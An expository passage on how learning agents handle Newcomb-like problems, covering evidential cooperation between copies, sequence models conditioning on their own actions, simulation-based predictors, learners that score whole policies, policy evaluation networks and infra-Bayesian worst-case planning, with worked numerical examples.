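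The agent's choice can be evidence about the opaque box because the agent is uncertain which policy it is following. This applies even with a policy predictor, which cannot foresee random draws. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be a program that one-boxes 90% of the time or one that one-boxes 10% of the time. If it one-boxes, it is the first program with probability 0.9, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.18. One-boxing is then worth 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8. If the agent knew which program it was, two-boxing would again be worth 5 more.

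Meulemans and colleagues apply this reasoning to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 3 and the other receives 0. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with boxes of 5 and 10, divided by 5.

The copies play many rounds, but each maximizes only its reward in the current round, so neither has a reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds. Each also starts out uncertain whether the other player is a copy, with prior probability α that the other follows the same policy and 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same set.

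Let b be the agent's current probability that the other player is a copy. The other player's probability of cooperating is then higher by b if the agent cooperates than if it defects. With these payoffs, cooperation has the higher conditional expectation when b exceeds one half. If α is below one half, both agents begin by defecting. Since copies always make the same move, every matching round can raise b. After k rounds of mutual defection,

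b = α / [α + (1 − α) mₖ]

where mₖ is the prior probability that a policy from the set would have defected in all k rounds.

Suppose that mₖ starts at 1, falls to 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 over the first three rounds, and approaches 0.1. With α = 0.2, b rises from 0.2 to 0.31, 0.43 and 0.54 over those rounds. Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate forever after. With α = 0.05, b never exceeds 0.35, so two identical agents that reason evidentially defect forever.

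The prior therefore determines whether the agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a large α, because describing one program that runs twice takes about half as much information as describing two different programs of similar complexity. But an agent whose prior comes from its training data won't necessarily have a large α.

### Where embedded agents settle

For a value-based learner facing a policy predictor, the possible resting points are the ratifiable policies. Meulemans and colleagues define a different kind of resting point for their agents, the subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions indicate about other agents. Those beliefs must also correctly predict what happens when all the agents follow their policies.

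Mutual cooperation between copies can meet both conditions in a single round, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each agent believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε, where ε is tiny. Given these beliefs, defecting would mean that the other player had almost certainly defected too, so cooperating is better. Both agents therefore cooperate, and in the limit as ε goes to zero, their beliefs exactly match what happens.

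The main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see every action. For any ε above zero, the agents' play will, after enough rounds, be an equilibrium of this kind with probability of at least 1 − ε, apart from an error of at most ε in their beliefs. The theorem requires two conditions:

- **Grain of uncertainty.** The agent's model gives every possible action a positive probability after every history, so that conditioning on it makes sense.
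- **Grain of truth.** The agent's prior gives a positive probability to the true universe, including the policy that the agent itself follows.

The second condition is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on its prior. If a designer adds the agent's policy to the list of hypotheses, the agent's predictions change, and its best policy may change to one that is not on the list. With several agents, adding one agent's policy to a second agent's list can change the second agent's policy.

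Meulemans and colleagues solve this with an idealised predictor that can make predictions about programs that themselves use it. No computer can run this predictor, and all the agents must share it. They expect any practical approximation to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and how much of the theory would still hold is an open question.

Subjective embedded equilibria are limited in what they can explain because, in general environments, where agents may be uncertain about their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent that believes every departure from its policy would be disastrous never departs from it, so it never learns whether it is right. In Newcomb's problem, both always one-boxing and always two-boxing can be equilibria.

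Random exploration would test such beliefs. Against a policy predictor, however, it would also remove a committed one-boxer's reason to one-box, as it does for a value-based learner. The one-boxer believes that two-boxing means an empty box, but the box would be full in the rounds where it two-boxed only to explore, even though it would be empty for an agent that always two-boxed.

### From theory to sequence models

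Meulemans and colleagues liken their agents to AI systems built on sequence models, which predict the next item in a series. When such a system acts as an agent, the series includes both its actions and its observations, so one model predicts both. The researchers suggest that many AI agents built on the same model might coordinate with little communication by recognising their similarity.

This is a conjecture about systems that differ in important ways from the agents in the theory. Those agents make exact Bayesian updates over a single continuous history, whereas developers train sequence models by gradient descent on many separate pieces of text or experience. Meulemans and colleagues say that making this training reliably approximate Bayesian prediction remains an open problem. Developers also often use the trained predictor only as a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning,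 instead of planning with it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) tests an agent that does plan with the predictor. The experimenters first train a sequence model on 200,000 games of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma between random players. To choose a move, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, then adjusts the model's own probability for each move according to the simulated rewards. After each phase of play, the experimenters add 20,000 new games to the data and train a new model on all of it.

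The planning step resembles EDT, because inserting a move into a sequence model and predicting what follows amounts to conditioning on that move. But cooperation in this experiment would not be clear evidence of evidential reasoning, because a causal agent that looks 15 rounds ahead can also cooperate to influence its partner's later moves. A clearer test would make agents care only about the current round, as in the theoretical example with two copies. In the experiment with Kimi K2.6, which used one-off games against copies, training led to defection, but the training rewarded the model's answers directly and did not have the model plan by predicting the other player's behavior.

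Even cooperation in a one-off game would not show which decision theory the agent follows. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with no model of itself can learn to cooperate with its copy by coming to believe that its environment imitates its moves. This agent wrongly treats its own cooperation as the cause of its copy's cooperation, but it behaves just like an agent that treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate.

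### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Conditioning on actions is risky when a model has learned from someone else's behaviour. Suppose one of two levers pays 10 every time and the other pays nothing. Experts with inside information pull the paying lever 90% of the time, and a sequence model learns from records of their pulls. The records don't include the inside information, and each lever pays in half of them.

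The model then has to act without the information and without seeing any payments until later. It imitates the experts by picking a lever at random, say the left one. In the records, the left lever paid in 90% of the cases where an expert pulled it, so the model now predicts that the left lever pays with probability 0.9. The correct probability is still one half, since the model's own pull was random. If it pulls the left lever again, the predicted probability rises to 0.988, although the model has observed nothing about the levers.

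In 2021, Pedro Ortega and co-authors analysed how sequence models mistake their own actions for evidence in this way. Treating those actions as interventions prevents the error. The model would then update its beliefs on its observations but not its actions, and its probability would stay at one half until it saw a payment.

A causal planner needs to treat its past actions as interventions, as well as its next one. In the causal theory of Everitt and colleagues, the agent treats only its next action as an intervention. Once taken, that action becomes part of the history h and counts as evidence about the hidden state. With a model learned from the experts' records, their causal agent would therefore also become 90% confident in the left lever after pulling it once.

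Meulemans and colleagues take the opposite view of interventions. They accept CDT for an agent that is separate from the system it models, but they argue that an agent inside that system would make worse predictions if it ignored the evidence its own choices provide. For example, two copies of one program tend to act alike, so a copy that ignores this misjudges what the other will do.

The two examples differ in whether the correlation in the model still holds when the agent itself acts. The experts' pulls depended on inside information that the imitator lacks, so the correlation disappears when the imitator takes over. With two copies, the same program produces both actions, so the correlation remains. An evidential agent that knew it was uninformed would not be misled about the levers, because it would condition on that fact too. A sequence model trained only on experts has no examples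 of uninformed agents from which to learn the difference.

### When the predictor runs the program

A causal agent may also one-box if the predictor works by simulating it. Neal argues that people should take both boxes when a predictor relies on statistical patterns and is only moderately accurate. Near-perfect prediction of a person, however, would require simulating that person's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious and have the same experiences as the real person. Someone choosing between one box and two could then not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation.

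The causal calculation changes if the agent might be a simulation run by the predictor, because the simulated agent's choice determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box. Suppose the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box if its single simulation one-boxes. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant. If it is the simulation, one-boxing gains the real participant 10. If it is the real participant, one-boxing loses 5. The expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so causal decision theory recommends one-boxing. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to receive the money.

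Neal acknowledges that such a predictor is science fiction for people, but it is ordinary for software, since anyone who has a copy of a program can run it. The argument then depends only on whether the program can tell a trial run from a real one, not on whether it is conscious. If the program can tell, or if the predictor analyses the code without running it, a causal agent in a real run has no reason to one-box.

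The argument also works for a predictor that runs the program n times and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the share of runs that one-boxed. Each trial run then has less influence, but there are more of them. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the n trial runs or the real run, one-boxing has an expected advantage of 5/(n + 1), which is about 0.45 for ten runs and positive for every n.

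A value-based learner would not normally discover this advantage, because its records contain only the rewards from real runs. Suppose the designer also recorded the trial runs and credited each one with the money earned in the next real run. With one trial run per real run, one-boxing would average 10 more than two-boxing in the trial runs and 5 less in the real ones. Its overall average would then be 2.5 higher, giving the learner a reason to one-box.

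Neal adds that if simulations are unreliable and the predictor therefore runs several, the participant may do best to choose at random. This can happen even when every simulation is faithful. Suppose the predictor runs the program three times, with independent random draws, and fills the opaque box if at least two runs one-box. A program that one-boxes with probability p then earns

10(3p² − 2p³) + 5(1 − p)

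on average. This is highest when p is about 0.91, where the program earns 10.22, compared with 10 for always one-boxing. At this probability, a causal agent that doesn't know which run it is in has no reason to change its policy, since one-boxing and two-boxing are equally good. But it also has no reason to change if it always two-boxes, which earns only 5, because a single trial run cannot change the majority.

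## Can a learner do better by scoring whole policies?

A learner that scores each policy instead of each action can learn to one-box against a policy predictor. With boxes of 5 and 10, it compares the 10 per round from always one-boxing with the 5 from always two-boxing. The dominance argument doesn't affect it because it never compares the two actions under the same forecast. However, there are far more policies than actions, and the learner must use each policy long enough for the predictor to respond to it.

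### Policies as levers

In the simplest version, the designer lists some candidate policies, such as one-boxing with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The learner deploys each candidate for a while, records its average reward, and then mostly uses the best one. If the predictor reads the deployed policy, each candidate has a fixed average payoff, so the learner faces an ordinary bandit with 11 levers. The theorem about ratifiable policies does not apply, since it covers only learners that choose actions by their estimated values. This learner aims for low policy regret and accepts high external regret.

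The table compares the ratifiable policies in several of the earlier problems with the best policy on a list in steps of 0.1.

| Problem | Ratifiable policy earns | Best listed policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 5 | 10 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | 6.67 | 6.65 |
| Coordination game | 2/3, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Penalty for uneven mixtures | −24 | 0.50 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | −3 | 0 |

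In asymmetric Death in Damascus, the learner does slightly worse than it could because its list omits the optimal probability of 2/3. But a list can help when no policy is optimal, as in Halpern's problem of the red and blue boxes. There, a learner with a list of probabilities in steps of 0.01 would take red with probability 0.99.

### Which decision theory this resembles

The learner scores each policy by estimating E[R | π], the expected reward given that policy, which resembles applying EDT to policies. CDT ranks policies the same way if the agent chooses its policy before the predictor examines it, because the policy then causes the forecast.

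Two newer theories are also close to scoring whole policies. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Functional decision theory (FDT) is one of the logical decision theories. The Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem* gives their rule as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." If the predictor works out what the algorithm will output, that output determines both the forecast and the action, so the agent one-boxes.

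These approaches agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about some others, such as XOR blackmail. In this problem, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or if there are termites and the owner won't pay.

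An owner who gets the letter and pays can be sure the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying doesn't remove termites. On average, owners who always pay lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while owners who never pay lose $10,000.

| Problem | CDT | EDT, for a single action | Scoring policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 90% accurate action predictor | Two boxes | One box | One box |
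| Smoking, without the tickle defence | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

A value-based learner that averaged only its rewards from rounds with a letter would pay, as EDT does, since in those rounds paying would always cost it $1,000 and refusing $1,000,000. A learner that scores policies also counts the rounds without a letter, where a policy of refusing does better. In the smoking case, it compares a population where everyone smokes with one where everyone abstains, and smoking scores higher.

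UDT and EDT applied to policies disagree in counterfactual mugging. Once an EDT agent knows the coin has landed tails, a policy of paying gains it nothing, because it has already missed the $10,000. Before the toss, that policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The learner's average also covers both outcomes of the toss, so it learns to pay, as UDT recommends. FDT makes the same recommendation as UDT if the algorithm's output is a policy. If the output is a single action, FDT cannot recommend a mixture, such as the coin toss in Death in Damascus.

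The resemblance to these theories is limited, because they apply to problems an agent meets only once. An agent can follow UDT by reasoning about how a predictor would treat policies the agent has never used. The learner has to try those policies, and if the forecasts don't change when it switches policies, it will learn to two-box.

### Natural selection as a policy scorer

*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models a process that scores policies without any individual learning. It randomly matches players from two populations, predictors and "predictees". Each predictee is one of two types. One type follows a Backtracking Principle, taking its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utilities, and one-boxes. The other follows a Disconnection Principle, ignoring its predictability, and two-boxes. The predictors can observe a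 predictee's type and so foresee its choice.

The approach is "indirect" because selection acts on ways of reasoning, which determine behaviour. Albert and Heiner conclude that evolution favours the Backtracking Principle when people are predictable.

Suppose that, in the example with boxes of 5 and 10, each type reproduces in proportion to its earnings. Backtrackers earn 10 and the others earn 5, so the ratio of backtrackers to others doubles each generation. If backtrackers start as 1% of the population, they are a majority after seven generations and more than 99% after fourteen.

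The result depends on how well the predictors can tell the types apart. If they recognise each type with 90% accuracy, backtrackers earn 9 and two-boxers earn 6, so backtrackers still spread. The advantage disappears at 75% accuracy, the same threshold as for an individual learner facing an action predictor. If the predictors see only the population as a whole and fill the box with a probability equal to the share of backtrackers, two-boxers always earn 5 more and take over.

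Albert and Heiner also use an explicit causal analysis to prove that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A predictee's type exists before the prediction and influences both the prediction and the choice, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

Mimicry is a harder problem for the model. A predictee that looked like a backtracker but took both boxes would earn 15 and outbreed all the others, at least until the predictors learned to recognise it. The model leaves this possibility out because it has only two types, both visible.

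### Learning value as a function of the policy

Scoring each policy separately is wasteful because similar policies usually earn similar rewards. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to predict a policy's total reward from a description of the policy. Unlike an ordinary value function, which gives the value of a state under one policy, their network takes the policy as its input and needs no state.

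The method has three steps:

1. Generate many random policies and run each one many times to estimate its average total reward.
2. Train the network to predict these rewards from the policies.
3. Start from a new random policy and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the network's prediction.

Most policies of interest are neural networks with thousands of weights, which makes them awkward to use as inputs to the evaluation network. Harb and colleagues instead represent each policy by a "fingerprint", the action probabilities it produces in a small set of artificial states. Training adjusts these states along with the rest of the evaluation network to make the policies' responses as informative as possible.

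In one test, the policies had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Harb and colleagues generated 1,000 policies, ran each for 100 episodes, discarded those that scored above 30 out of a possible 100, and trained the network on the rest. With 20 probing states, the third step still produced nearly optimal policies from every starting point. The method failed when they used the raw weights of multi-layer policies as input. In a harder test with a simulated swimming worm, all five policies they improved scored higher than the published results of three leading algorithms. That test used 2,000 policies with 500 runs each, a million runs in total.

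All these tests used ordinary Markov decision processes, but the method should carry over to Newcomb-like problems because it learns from the total reward each policy earned, including any effect of the predictor's response. In Newcomb's problem, the fingerprint is the probability p of one-boxing, and the network would learn the line 5 + 5p. If the learner draws a new p at random for every round and fits a straight line to the rewards, it needs about 24 rounds before the slope is twice its standard error, compared with about 480 if it tests only the policies p = 0.4 and p = 0.6.

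The method can misjudge a policy's payoff when the predictor's response changes abruptly. In Halpern's problem, a network trained on policies that take the red box between 10% and 90% of the time would predict $1,000 for taking it every time, but the true payoff is zero. Harb and colleagues guard against such errors by running each policy produced in the third step and keeping the one with the highest observed reward.

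### Later work on policy evaluation

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes value functions that take the policy's parameters directly as inputs. These functions can evaluate a policy as a whole, from a given state, or after a given action in a state. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) also studies value functions that take both a state and a policy as inputs.

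In Newcomb-like problems, a learner that takes the policy as an input also has to choose the p that maximises the policy's average reward. A function of the action and the policy would learn that one-boxing yields 10p and two-boxing yields 5 + 10p, so a learner that picks the better action for its current p two-boxes. Choosing p by the policy's average reward also takes into account how p changes the reward for each action.

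*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) combines this work with fingerprints in an algorithm that learns during play. The algorithm adds random noise to the current policy's parameters, runs the altered policy for one episode and stores the total reward. It then retrains the evaluation network on all the stored results and uses it to improve the policy. This exploration suits a policy predictor, because the learner tries altered policies, which the predictor can read, instead of taking occasional random actions.

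These descriptions of policies can be very compact. Faccio and colleagues reproduced nearly optimal behaviour in the swimming task by specifying what to do in only three learned states, and in a task with a hopping robot they needed five. They compare the evaluation network to a teacher who learns both which questions to ask students and how to grade the answers. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) uses fingerprints to describe networks that estimate action values, as part of an exploration method.

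### Planning for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues take a different approach, based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. It addresses what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where an agent has no good grounds for assigning probabilities to the possibilities. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a set of hypotheses without probabilities, and choose the policy with the highest guaranteed value:

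max over π of [ min over hypotheses h of E(R | π, h) ]

Suppose one lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It keeps doing so even if the first lever has paid well so far, because an adversary might be setting the probabilities.

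In the full theory, each hypothesis also has a weight and a constant. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the constant keeps the value they contributed, so the agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

Aryal and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this caution in a bandit problem where the better lever might be a trap that occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds contained the trap, a Bayesian agent that had assigned the trap a probability of 1% had a median regret of 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right probability did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability.

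### The infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. One-boxing therefore yields 10 or 0, and two-boxing yields 11 or 1. The agent calculates the value of each policy in a grid of candidates and selects the best. It then draws an action from that policy and passes both the policy and the action to the environment.

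Their noisy predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability f = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α is its accuracy. The policy earns 10f on average from the opaque box and 1 − p from the transparent one:

10f + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The value rises with p if 20α is more than 11, so always one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55, and always two-boxing is best when α is below 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy at each accuracy.

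Because the agent was given the reward table and the predictor's accuracy, it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty, so the worst case was the same as the ordinary expected value. The agent one-boxed because it compared policies, and any planner that did the same calculation would have made the same choice. Aryal and colleagues say that the agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they acknowledge that EDT also recommends one-boxing here. They object that EDT gets the causal structure wrong and can misbehave in similar problems.

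The result would change if the agent knew only that the accuracy α is between 0.5 and 1. Always one-boxing then guarantees 5, and always two-boxing guarantees 1. Tossing a fair coin earns 5.5 at every accuracy, because the forecast is then one-boxing half the time. The worst-case agent would therefore toss a coin, even against a perfect predictor, where always one-boxing would earn 10.

It would also never discover its mistake. While it tosses a coin, its rewards have the same distribution whatever the accuracy α is, so it can't learn α from them. It would one-box only if it knew from the start that α was above 0.55.

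### How the theory handles predictors

Aryal and colleagues' program receives a formula for how the forecast depends on the policy. Under the theory behind it, an agent can instead reach the same answer from a set of hypotheses about what a perfect predictor has forecast. The agent assigns no probabilities to these forecasts. If its action contradicts a forecast, the theory treats that case as logically impossible and gives it the best possible score, so it can never be the worst case.

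The forecast of two-boxing is then impossible for a one-boxer, so the worst remaining case is a full box, while a two-boxer's is an empty one. The agent therefore one-boxes. If a learning agent considers this set of hypotheses, it must come to one-box in repeated play to achieve low regret. The same construction leads the agent to refuse in XOR blackmail and to pay in counterfactual mugging.

The worst-case rule fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take it alone. If the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing, the box is empty and the agent never gets to prove the prediction wrong. This case therefore remains possible, and it is equally bad whether or not the agent would have one-boxed, so the rule gives the agent no reason to one-box on seeing a full box.

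A little noise solves this problem in the long run. If the predictor fills the box by mistake in 1% of rounds, an agent that would one-box will eventually have a chance to contradict the wrong forecast. The probability that no such mistake occurs in 500 rounds is less than 1%. The general condition, called pseudocausality, is that no suboptimal policy leads only to situations where the agent acts exactly as an optimal policy would. When a problem meets this condition, an agent that is optimal under the infra-Bayesian model becomes optimal in the original problem as it gives more weight to later rounds.

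### What it costs to score policies

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and two actions in each, a value-based learner needs 20 estimates. A list of policies that varies the probability of choosing an action in each state in steps of 0.1 has 11¹⁰ entries, or about 26 billion. Evaluation networks and the gradient methods for finding optimal policies avoid such lists, but they rely on similar policies having similar values.

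Each score also takes many rounds to measure. The learner needs about 180 rounds of the mixed policy before the difference in score between always one-boxing and one-boxing 90% of the time is twice its standard error. If the mixed policy one-boxes 99% of the time, the learner needs about 2,000 rounds, though choosing the wrong policy would then lower the payoff by only 0.05 per round. In XOR blackmail, the learner needs about 80,000 rounds of each policy, because the rare $1,000,000 losses make a difference of $990 hard to detect.

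The predictor must also respond to each trial. Suppose it takes m rounds to notice a change, and the learner alternates between trials of always one-boxing and always two-boxing. For the first m rounds of each trial, the forecast still fits the previous policy. One-boxing gets the higher score only if each trial lasts more than 4m rounds. If other drivers took three months to notice that a car had become more assertive, the manufacturer would have to keep each driving style for more than a year, or discard the results from the first three months of each trial.

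The method can fail entirely if the learner chooses which policy to try at random, as EXP3 in batches can. If the learner tosses a coin before each round to choose between the two policies, and the predictor cannot foresee the result, the box is full equally often in both kinds of trial, so two-boxing scores higher. The learner can avoid this by following a fixed timetable, which the predictor can work out from the program. It can still randomise in Death in Damascus, because the timetable can assign it a policy of tossing a coin.
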